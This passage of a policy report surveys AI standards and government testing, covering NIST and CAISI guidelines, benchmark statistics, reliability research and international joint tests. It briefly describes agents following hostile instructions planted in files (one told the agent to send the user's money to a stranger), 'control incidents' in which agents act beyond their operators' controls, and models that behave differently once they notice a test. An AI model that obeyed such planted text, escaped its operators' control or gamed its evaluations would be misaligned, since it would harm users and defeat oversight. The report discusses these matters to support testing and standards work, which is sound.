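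The testers take priorities from the rest of government. The 2025 Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models, and in September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

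The DeepSeek result matters to any company choosing a model for an agent, whatever its view of the rivalry between the two countries. But CAISI has to promote American dominance, which gives it a reason to want American models to look better. Foreign readers can check its results only by repeating the tests, so CAISI needs to explain its methods in enough detail for others to use them. This matters more now that the centre has stopped publishing its test reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) includes that change among several concerns about the centre's budget, leadership and independence.

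The testers also pass priorities to the rest of NIST, mostly through guidelines. Three documents from 2026 show how.

### From model tests to AI 800-2

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. In an automated benchmark evaluation, software or another AI model scores the answers, so a tester can quickly put thousands of questions to several models. Two testers can still get different scores for the same model if, for example, one allows it several attempts at each question or runs it through a different cloud provider.

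CAISI wrote NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, to make such tests more consistent. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre drew on its experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. It wrote mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. It also invited comments from people who read the results, such as procurement specialists.

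The draft's three parts follow the order of a test. For example, an insurer choosing between two models for sorting claims would first decide what it wants to learn and pick a benchmark that measures it. It would then set up the test and run both models. Finally, it would analyse the scores and report them so that others can judge how much they mean. NIST covers some of the statistics in a separate report, AI 800-3.

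CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Among other things, it asked which practices people already followed and which were only emerging. NIST makes a similar judgement about whole topics, such as test datasets or explainability, when it sorts them into its three tiers, but here commenters could judge each step of a test. A standards committee would need to know which practices were only emerging, because a requirement based on one would commit companies to something few people had tried. But CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so a committee that took up the text later would have to rely on CAISI's account of them.

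In July 2026 the international network's guide still cited the initial draft. Even a final version would be a guideline, and it would have to go through a committee, most likely SC 42, to become an international standard. The guideline could supply some of the test methods that NIST's TEVV zero draft leaves out. CAISI had turned its testing experience into draft advice within about two years of its first agreements with developers, but that advice was not yet a standard.

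### Measuring how much AI helps people

A benchmark shows what a model can do on its own, but how much the model helps its user is often more important. A model might answer difficult biology questions correctly and still give a novice little practical help beyond what an internet search would provide. A model with middling scores might still help a lot if it keeps explaining things to someone who would otherwise have given up.

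Researchers measure this help, which they call "uplift", by randomly assigning participants to two groups. One group does a set of tasks with the AI system, and the other does the same tasks with whatever people would normally use, such as a search engine. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the AI and not to one group being more skilled.

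On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published a first draft of guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Anyone can comment until 22 February 2027. The draft follows CAISI's statement in January that it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation.

These studies are useful to security testers because a government worried about misuse wants to know whether a model helps people do dangerous tasks they could not otherwise do. They are harder to run than benchmarks because researchers have to recruit and pay participants, and a developer may release a better model before the work is finished. The result also depends on who takes part, since an expert and a beginner may gain very different amounts from the same system. Common practices cannot remove these problems, but they could make it easier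 to tell whether two studies produced conflicting findings about the model or simply tested different people.

### Incidents during training and testing

The third document deals with AI agents that get out of their operator's control during training or testing. CAISSI wrote it with a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) came out on 16 October. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies think it may also help companies that deploy such agents. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

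The agencies' definitions may prove as useful as the practices. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. The agencies do not count misbehavior caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as a control incident, because somebody did instruct the agent.

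They also separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that broke into another company's computers on its own initiative would cause both. One that made an unauthorised payment would cause a control incident even if it hacked nothing. Incident counts aren't comparable when companies use different definitions, so these definitions could help the NIST-edited ISO/IEC project on AI incident reporting.

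The document takes its structure from NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, which organisations already use to plan for attacks. According to Executive Gov, it also draws on feedback from Task Group 8 and on experience of running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards at CAISSI, another part of NIST. Without the older guidance, the testers would probably have taken longer to produce the document.

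The work is now influencing older guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists an update of SP 800-61, the agency's main publication on responding to cybersecurity incidents, among areas for future work. MeriTalk reported that the update may have two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. SP 800-61 reaches far more organisations than the few that train advanced agents.

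Some of the new work is not ready for a standard. For example, a scale for the severity of incidents was left to future work, and new technical solutions are expected to keep changing how companies carry out the practices. This also supports the division of labour that the Oxford researchers propose, with the definitions in a standard and the methods in guidance that the agencies can revise.

### Testers outside the standards system

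Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no formal place in the standards system. To make one of its methods a standard, it has to persuade BSI's committee, as a company or university would.

The Institute has also gained influence through Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations that it released in 2024. Inspect sends questions to a model, records the answers and scores them, so testers who use it tend to work in similar ways without having agreed to a standard. The members of the international network cite it, alongside Singapore's Moonshot, as an example of a useful framework, and they also refer readers to the Institute's advice on getting the best performance out of a model. This kind of influence spreads quickly because nobody has to vote on it. But an organisation that dislikes a choice made in the software lacks the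 right to comment or appeal that it would have in a standards committee.

France has brought testing and metrology closer together. In early 2025 it launched INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, as a partnership of four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the metrology institute LNE, and PEReN, a government team with expertise in digital regulation. LNE's staff can therefore work on repeatability and uncertainty while the partners are designing a test, rather than afterward. AFNOR, the French member of ISO, is not one of the four, so France still needs a separate step to get a method into an international standard.

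Britain's quickest success came from its cybersecurity officials, not its model testers. In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development with CISA and agencies from other countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drafted a code of practice based on them, consulted on it in 2024, and published the final version in January 2025. Its 13 principles include training staff about threats, tracking assets such as models and data, documenting how the system was built, testing it, and disposing of data and models properly.

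The government took the code to ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications and related technologies. Companies and government bodies can join ETSI directly, so a government can propose a text without going through its national standards body. In April 2025, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code. A European standard, EN 304 223, followed in early 2026 after a vote by national standards organisations.

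The text went from a national code to a European standard in about a year, while ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years from the start of its project. The code moved faster partly because officials had already consulted the public and agreed the main ideas with other governments. It also consists mostly of general principles based on established cybersecurity, which are easier to agree on than the details of a test. This is good evidence that government security expertise can move quickly into a standard, and that higher-level norms suit standards bodies. It is weaker evidence about methods for testing the newest models, because the code does not try to prescribe them.

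### The international network

The US AI Safety Institute founded an international network of similar bodies in November 2024. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members originally called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but later dropped "safety" from the name and refocused on the science of evaluation. The membership is close to Fort's first model, since every member except Kenya signed the Seoul Declaration.

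CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, along with representatives of industry and technical organisations, to discuss automated evaluations. The network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on 13 February 2026. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts, such as the draft of AI 800-2, which was still open for public comment for another six weeks. Ten governmental members had broadly settled on an approach before American companies and researchers had finished commenting on it. This is faster than any route through ISO, but it gives outsiders less chance to change the result.

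The July 2026 guide builds on AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators, the organisations that test AI systems made by others. The network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. It takes them through the work in order:

1. Decide why you are testing, and define exactly what you want to measure.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures it, and check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and that models are unlikely to have seen them in training.
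3. Design the test and adjust it until the model can show what it is able to do.
4. Write the code, try it on a small sample, run the full test, and keep detailed records.
5. Read the records for signs of error, cheating or a model that behaves differently because it has noticed the test.

The advice on adjusting a test shows what testers have learned from experience. A model may do badly because a question was unclear, so evaluators reword their instructions and change the settings to get a fair result. But if they keep adjusting until the score on certain questions goes up, they may find wording that suits only those questions. The guide therefore recommends dividing the benchmark into three separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use five to explore, 150 to refine the wording, and the remaining 45 only once, for the reported score. The network calls reporting a score on the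 questions used for adjustment one of the most common and serious mistakes in testing.

Another rule is that evaluators comparing models should always grade their answers in the same way, but need not always give them the same instructions. The prompt should stay the same when the aim is to see how it affects each model, but evaluators may need to word the question differently for each model when the aim is to learn what each can do.

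The network limited the guide to existing automated tests. It excluded red-teaming, most problems specific to testing agents, uplift studies, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also left out how to interpret the results, so two governments could follow the guide, get the same score and disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release. Agreeing on the procedure would still help them, because they would know they disagreed about the acceptable level of risk and not about the measurement.

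The guide could also help companies that have to satisfy regulators. The network points out that the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both within the test and outside it. A developer that followed the guide would have better evidence that its evaluations meet these requirements, though the guide has no legal force.

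To turn the guide into an international standard, the members would have to take it to SC 42, where China and many other countries outside the network also vote. Those countries might readily accept the procedures, since rules for splitting a benchmark are not political. But they may be more suspicious of the text because CAISI helped to shape it while one of CAISI's stated aims in the network was to "reflect American values".

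### Whether security testing makes "trustworthy" too narrow

NIST's list of trustworthy qualities goes well beyond security, but CAISI's testing mandate concentrates on national security and does not mention bias or privacy. The British government made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks. If testing teams set the priorities for standards, standards for the qualities they do not test may take a long time to arrive. The delay would most hurt people harmed by ordinary systems, such as an applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejects.

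The main reply is that methods developed for security tests can be used to test other qualities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool. An employer may care most about not missing strong candidates or about not passing weak ones, and the evaluator has to know which before choosing how to score the tool. An evaluator could then test fairness by calculating the same score separately for men and women. The advice to run each question several times, report the uncertainty and check automated scoring against human judgement applies equally to testing a customer service chatbot.

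Uplift studies adapt especially well to other uses. Researchers can use the same experiment to test whether a model helps someone with a dangerous task or helps a nurse write better notes, if they change the tasks and participants. NIST is already working with OpenMined, an organisation that makes software for testing AI without exposing a developer's model or a data owner's records, on research that it expects to inform voluntary standards for measuring AI's effects, including on productivity.

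NIST also tests AI for purposes other than security. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a programme whose first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme uses data that NIST keeps private, so that models cannot have learned the answers in training. Security testers need to keep their questions private for the same reason.

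The reply is convincing about methods, but it has two limits. First, security testers often want to know the worst a model could do, because an attacker may need only one success. A loan applicant is affected by how the system usually behaves and whether it treats some groups worse, and testing for those things requires different samples and statistics. Second, automated tests favour whatever a machine can score. The network itself warns that evaluators may end up measuring a convenient substitute for the quality they care about. For example, it is hard to score automatically whether an explanation helps the person who receives it.

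Someone also has to pay for the methods to be used. CAISSI could probably test hiring tools for fairness with its current skills, but that is not among its six tasks, so another agency, a company or a charity would have to ask for the test before any standard could use the results.

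## Can trustworthiness be measured well enough to standardise?

The four views differ partly because people disagree about whether AI can currently be measured well enough to base standards on. NIST has published a good deal of relevant research since 2025, some of it on benchmark scores. These are the most developed kind of AI measurement, but even they are easy to misread.

### What a benchmark score measures

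Evaluators usually report a benchmark result as one number, the share of questions a model answered correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that this number can be used to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on exactly these questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included. A bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions cares about generalised accuracy, because customers will ask questions that are not in the benchmark.

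The two quantities have different uncertainties. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, always gives the same answer to the same question, and gets 70 questions right. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would calculate a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028,

or plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. But 900 of the answers are repeats that add no information. The evaluator has only 100 separate results, so the margin for similar questions is

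1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.090,

or plus or minus 9.0 points. For these 100 questions alone, repetition adds no uncertainty, because another run would give 70% again. The 2.8 figure is too small for generalised accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy.

Another model could also score 70% by having a 70% chance of success on every question each time it tries. Each of its answers is new evidence, so 2.8 points would be about right for both quantities. In general, the variance of an estimate of generalised accuracy is

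B / n + W / (n × k),

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of attempts at each, B is the variation between questions and W is the variation between attempts at the same question. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. For the consistent model W is zero, so the evaluator would need 1,000 different questions to get the margin down to 2.8 points.

Which model looks better can depend on whether the comparison covers only the benchmark's questions or similar questions too. Suppose two models always give the same answers when retested, and the first gets 70 of 100 questions right while the second gets 76. The second model answers 13 questions correctly that the first got wrong, and misses 7 that the first got right. It is certainly six points better on this benchmark, but its estimated lead on similar questions is six points plus or minus 8.7, so the first model might be just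 as good.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalised accuracy. A common way to calculate margins of error, dividing the spread of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid margins for generalised accuracy but much wider margins than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

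### A statistical model of the questions

The report also tries out a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical technique that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of AI research, contains an example in which language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Without its term for the type of question, the formula is

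log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β + r.

Here p is the probability of a "yes", α is a baseline, β is an adjustment for the language model, and r is an adjustment for the research paper. The statisticians treat r as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes the model "mixed".

In NIST's version, p is the probability of a correct answer and r reflects the difficulty of the benchmark question. If α + β is 0.85, the language model has about a 70% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. The chance falls to about 24% on a much harder question (r = −2) and rises to about 95% on a much easier one (r = +2). Generalised accuracy is the average of p over the whole curve, including questions that nobody has written.

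NIST found that this method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower margins. It relies on more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them. It also produced information that an average hides:

- Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models.
- The difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned were only weakly related to what the models found difficult. People and language models may struggle with different questions, or the labels may be wrong.
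- A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results varied more from question to question.

The method works best with large sets of cheap questions. Tests of AI agents are expensive, so evaluators often have few tasks and few attempts at each. For such sparse data, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends other methods that show how uncertain the estimates are. It also warns that a formula that adds separate effects for the task and the model may understate how much they interact, since a task that is easy for one agent can be hard for another.

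None of these methods shows whether the benchmark is a fair sample. The margin of 9.0 points assumes that the 100 questions resemble a random draw from the wider class, but in practice someone chose them. A model's score on bar exam questions might be a poor predictor of how well it handles letters from a law firm's clients, however carefully the evaluator calculates the margin.

But the research is good enough to support a reporting standard. A committee could require evaluators to state which accuracy they mean, how many questions and attempts they used, and how they calculated the margin. This would prevent errors like the 2.8 figure without requiring agreement on the best benchmark.

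### Accuracy and reliability

A high score does not mean that a system is reliable. NIST's risk framework borrows an ISO definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers responding to CAISI's draft advice on benchmarks complained that today's tests measure almost nothing but accuracy. They proposed to divide reliability into four parts, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and industrial control:

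- Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change, for example when a user rewords a request or a connected service fails.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety is how much harm its failures cause.

The two models that scored 70% show why consistency matters. A company could find the 30 questions that the consistent model always gets wrong and give those to a person, but it could not do this with the other model, which fails on different questions each time. The company might therefore prefer the consistent model, even though its generalised accuracy is harder to estimate.

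The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. The agents often coped well with technical faults but could fail when someone reworded a request. Most could not tell which tasks they would get right and which they would get wrong. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers described the findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and developers have released stronger models since.

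People who want standards now can use this as evidence that methods for measuring reliability already exist. The researchers told NIST the same, and suggested that AI could follow aviation, where systems must meet stricter reliability targets if their failure would have worse consequences. But they also found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, which supports the case for waiting. Because of these errors, an agent that was confident and right could be marked as overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. They concluded that faulty benchmarks may distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores.

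### Robustness depends on the use

Robustness shows how difficult it is to write one test for every system. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the word has no usable meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what").

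Two of their examples explain the first part. A filter that picks videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A system for spotting shoplifters might accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves. If both systems face poor-quality video, a tester should check whether the filter still keeps harmful videos out and the shoplifting system still catches most thieves.

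The second part varies just as much. A self-driving car has to withstand deliberate attempts to mislead it, but such attacks may not matter to an epidemiologist who uses AI to forecast the spread of a virus. A medical system may need to work across different scanner models, patient sizes or radiation doses. The type of data and the design of the model also affect which tests make sense.

Tamponi and colleagues find that the planned standards don't reach this level of detail. At the time, European bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, SC 42's overview for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a later part on tests and metrics could cover every situation. They want general standards to set out shared principles and terms, and separate sector standards to identify the relevant changes and tests. They also propose a public repository of benchmarks and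 good practice, which providers could add to and which would be easier to update than a standard.

The argument rests on examples and a literature review, not an experiment. It is still convincing because it explains why better laboratory work would not be enough to produce a single robustness score. A general standard could require providers to name the performance measure, the changes they tested and the drop in performance they consider tolerable. A hospital's supplier and a car maker would give different answers, and a sector committee could judge whether they were reasonable.

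### What the ARIA pilot found

NIST tried a broader kind of measurement in its programme on Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe, five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application attempted one or more of three scenarios that stood in for more serious risks:

- In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information.
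- In Meal Planner, it had to respect dietary needs and preferences, as a stand-in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel information, as a stand-in for the risk that AI confidently states falsehoods.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. Model testing used fixed prompts, red teamers tried to break the rules, and field testers used the applications as ordinary people might. Some of the red-teaming was open to the public. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run a virtual event in September and October 2024 in which participants tried to get bad answers out of three language models.

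Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and combined them in a "measurement tree". *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with four data points, 1 and 3 on one branch and 2 and 2 on another. If each level takes the average, both branches and the whole tree score 2. If each level takes the highest value, the branches score 3 and 2 and the tree scores 3. Readers can look down the tree to see where a score came from.

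Greenberg and colleagues published trees for three of the applications, based on 196 conversations and on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

| | Travel (Pathfinder) | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

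The meal planner got the worst score in model testing, though field testers were fairly content with it. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults the annotators noticed, that the application coped badly with scripted prompts, or that the prompts did not resemble real use. The script had only eight prompts for this scenario, including a request for hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The overall score also depends heavily on taking the highest of the three test scores, as an average would have given the meal planner about 4.2 instead of 6.3.

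Some of the underlying judgements were uncertain too. NIST (2025) reports pre-calibration counts in which annotators deciding whether an application had broken its rules answered yes 185 times, answered no 445 times and could not tell 111 times. In field tests, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous content. They may have been equally wordy, or the item may not distinguish between applications.

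According to its *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* slides, NIST planned for ARIA to cover all seven of its trustworthy characteristics, but the pilot scored only one, validity and reliability. The team matched questions to that characteristic after testing, and intends to do so beforehand in future. It chose not to rank the applications because it had not yet worked out how to calculate the uncertainty of a measurement tree. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, an official said that a single number is often not enough for systems this complex.

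The pilot is good evidence for testing AI with people, because the three kinds of test disagreed in informative ways. But a committee could standardise little of it yet, because two laboratories could build different trees from the same conversations, and nobody knows how much their scores would differ.

### Customised tests and withheld data

NIST has since tried two ways to deal with the variety of AI systems. The first lets each organisation design its own assessment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft on 7 August, open for comment until 6 October. An organisation puts a system through "events" and uses "tools" to collect data on "blocks", the concepts it wants to measure.

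*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages. An organisation first sets out its objectives and organises the work around them, then defines and builds the assessment, applies it and measures the results, and finally combines and questions its findings. A hospital considering software that writes up consultations might decide that omitted symptoms matter most. It could test the software on invented consultations, try it on one ward, and then check whether the two sets of results agreed.

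The draft doesn't list tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, approves because organisations tend to turn assessments into checklists. He notes that NIST discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, a developer that tunes a model to one benchmark may raise its score without making it work better for customers.

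This flexibility means the framework can't do what many people want from a standard, which is to let buyers compare results from suppliers that design their own assessments. In the July 2025 outline of its zero draft on TEVV, NIST said test methods were changing too much to prescribe. The agency seems to think committees can standardise how people plan a test sooner than the test itself.

The second approach is a common test with secret data, which NIST offers through the testbed programme it launched in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can supply private datasets with a task, developers can submit models, and NIST runs the tests itself. The first three tests, as NIST's *AITE Overview* describes them, are narrow:

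| Task | Trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images for the control of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Average squared error |
| Helping to check variations in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms, giving each a weight. Choosing the weights takes judgement as well as measurement, since a missed fire and a needless call-out have very different consequences. Publishing the weights would at least let people see and dispute that judgement.

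According to NIST (2026), AITE began with results from a single model. The agency hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests over four phases, which have no fixed dates. Defense One (2026) reported that the first evaluations would start in August. NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of its scores. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, so the tests may not cover the subjects that matter most to the public.

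Supporters of measurement-led standards would like much about AITE, including its neutral tester, fixed scoring method and stated uncertainty. But outsiders cannot inspect the questions, so they have to trust NIST to catch errors like those in τ-bench. AITE's first tests also measure only whether models can do a job, which is the first of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### Joint tests by several governments

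The international network of government testing bodies has published three joint exercises. The UK AI Security Institute dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025, and the network published the third in July 2025. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the exercise was meant to build a better, shared way of testing across languages.

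The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain that the main aim was to learn about methods and that the models' results were secondary. The fraud and leakage part used 158 tasks, half on each risk, in English and eight other languages. Most came from existing benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud.

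The testers gave each task to two agents, using simulated tools so that mistakes could do no real harm. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent opened contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it ignored that instruction, but failed if it also refused the innocent request. This rule prevents an agent from getting a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

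Two other language models then judged every run, and people checked the judgements. The "discrepancy rate" was the share of tasks on which a person and a judge model gave different verdicts on whether the agent had passed. Automated judges would make testing much cheaper, so a standard might well rely on them if this rate were low. But the people could see the models' verdicts while making their own, which may have influenced their answers and made the rate too low. A future exercise could avoid this by hiding the verdicts.

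The exercise also showed how much work it takes to run the same test in two countries. Translating the tasks was fairly simple, but the tools were code, and participants had to discuss which parts a programmer in each country would write in the local language, the kind of small choice that could change a score.

The network has not yet fully run an independent comparison between laboratories of the kind metrologists use. For fraud and leakage, Singapore ran the main tests and the other members annotated the results in their own languages, although France and South Korea also ran variations. The cybersecurity part came closer, since three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran evaluations (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in all three exercises,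 the members who led also ran the models. If most participants only label another laboratory's output, the exercise cannot show whether they would have got the same output themselves.

### Which qualities are ready

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides methods for testing agents into those usable now and those that still need validation for such systems, and identifies gaps with no known method. Methods for measuring NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI vary in much the same way. NIST has not specified what result would make a topic ready to standardise, so the last column gives some plausible candidates.

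| Characteristic | How far measurement has come | A result that would suggest it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Usable statistics for accuracy; early methods for consistency and predictability | Laboratories agree within their stated uncertainty, and scores predict performance on real work |
| Safe | Staged tests with pass and fail rules; little evidence on how often harm occurs in use | Systems that do worse in staged tests also cause more incidents of the same kind |
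| Secure and resilient | Testers can score known attacks and defined changes to the input; a failed attack proves little | Separate red teams with equal time and access find similar weaknesses |
| Accountable and transparent | An auditor can check whether documents and named roles exist; no natural unit of measurement | Buyers with the documents choose suitable systems more often than buyers without them |
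| Explainable and interpretable | Many techniques, but no agreement on which ones help | People who see an explanation catch more of the system's mistakes |
| Privacy-enhanced | Testers can try to extract training data, but a pass covers only the methods they tried | Testers recover a known share of marked records that someone placed in the training data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Gaps between groups are easy to count once someone has chosen a measure | Laboratories find the same gap, using a measure that law or the sector has chosen |

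Most of these qualities require agreement between laboratories, but agreement is not enough. Everyone who used the faulty τ-bench answer key would have made the same mistake, and their results might have matched very well. Several of the candidates therefore also compare the score with something outside the test.

That comparison is hardest for safety, because serious incidents are rare and companies may not report them. A safety score can also reflect other abilities, such as how well a model understands the question. Ai2, an AI research institute, has built a tool called BenchMIRT to separate the abilities behind a score, using results from 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, 10 of which test safety. If a model's safety score rises mainly because it reasons better, a regulator should be wary of treating the rise as evidence of safer behaviour.

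A fairly ordinary experiment would help with explainability. Researchers could randomly assign loan officers to receive an AI system's recommendations alone, with a real explanation, or with a plausible explanation that contained no real information. If the officers given real explanations caught more errors than the other two groups, a committee would have reason to standardise that type of explanation for that job. If the officers given empty explanations did equally well, the real ones were probably just reassuring people.

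Standardising fairness requires deciding which measure to use, as well as measuring accurately. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants picks 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Among qualified applicants, it picks 100% of both groups, so the gap is zero. Laboratories could agree on both gaps without settling which one a standard should limit.

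## Can committees keep up, and who takes part in them?

Even when laboratories agree on how to measure a quality such as fairness, a committee still has to turn the method into a standard. Critics say committees are too slow for a technology that changes within months, and that most people with time to sit on them work for large companies. The two complaints are connected because some ways of speeding up a committee make it harder for small organisations to follow its work.

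### How long AI standards take

ISO/IEC 42001 took about 40 months from project start to publication. SC 42 works on many documents at once. By NIST's count, it had published 28, including technical reports, by June 2024, six years after its first meeting. That is between four and five a year.

The European standards for the AI Act are behind schedule. They were due by early 2025, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) shows that much of the drafting had barely begun a year after the Commission's request.

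| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request for standards |
| May 2024 | JTC 21 is still proposing a project on quality management and agreeing on a table of contents for the risk management standard |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fit together |
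| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures; the quality management draft is about to go out for enquiry |
| Late 2025 | JTC 21 presents a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments |
| February 2026 | The Commission has still not cited any standard for the Act |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems |
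| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286, on quality management |

EN 18286 covers one of the ten topics in the request, and the Commission cited it nearly 14 months after the deadline for all ten. The drafting was not unusually slow, since the standard took about 29 months from proposal to citation, including the Commission's legal check, compared with 40 months for ISO/IEC 42001. A good part of the delay came before the project started.

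### What held the European standards up

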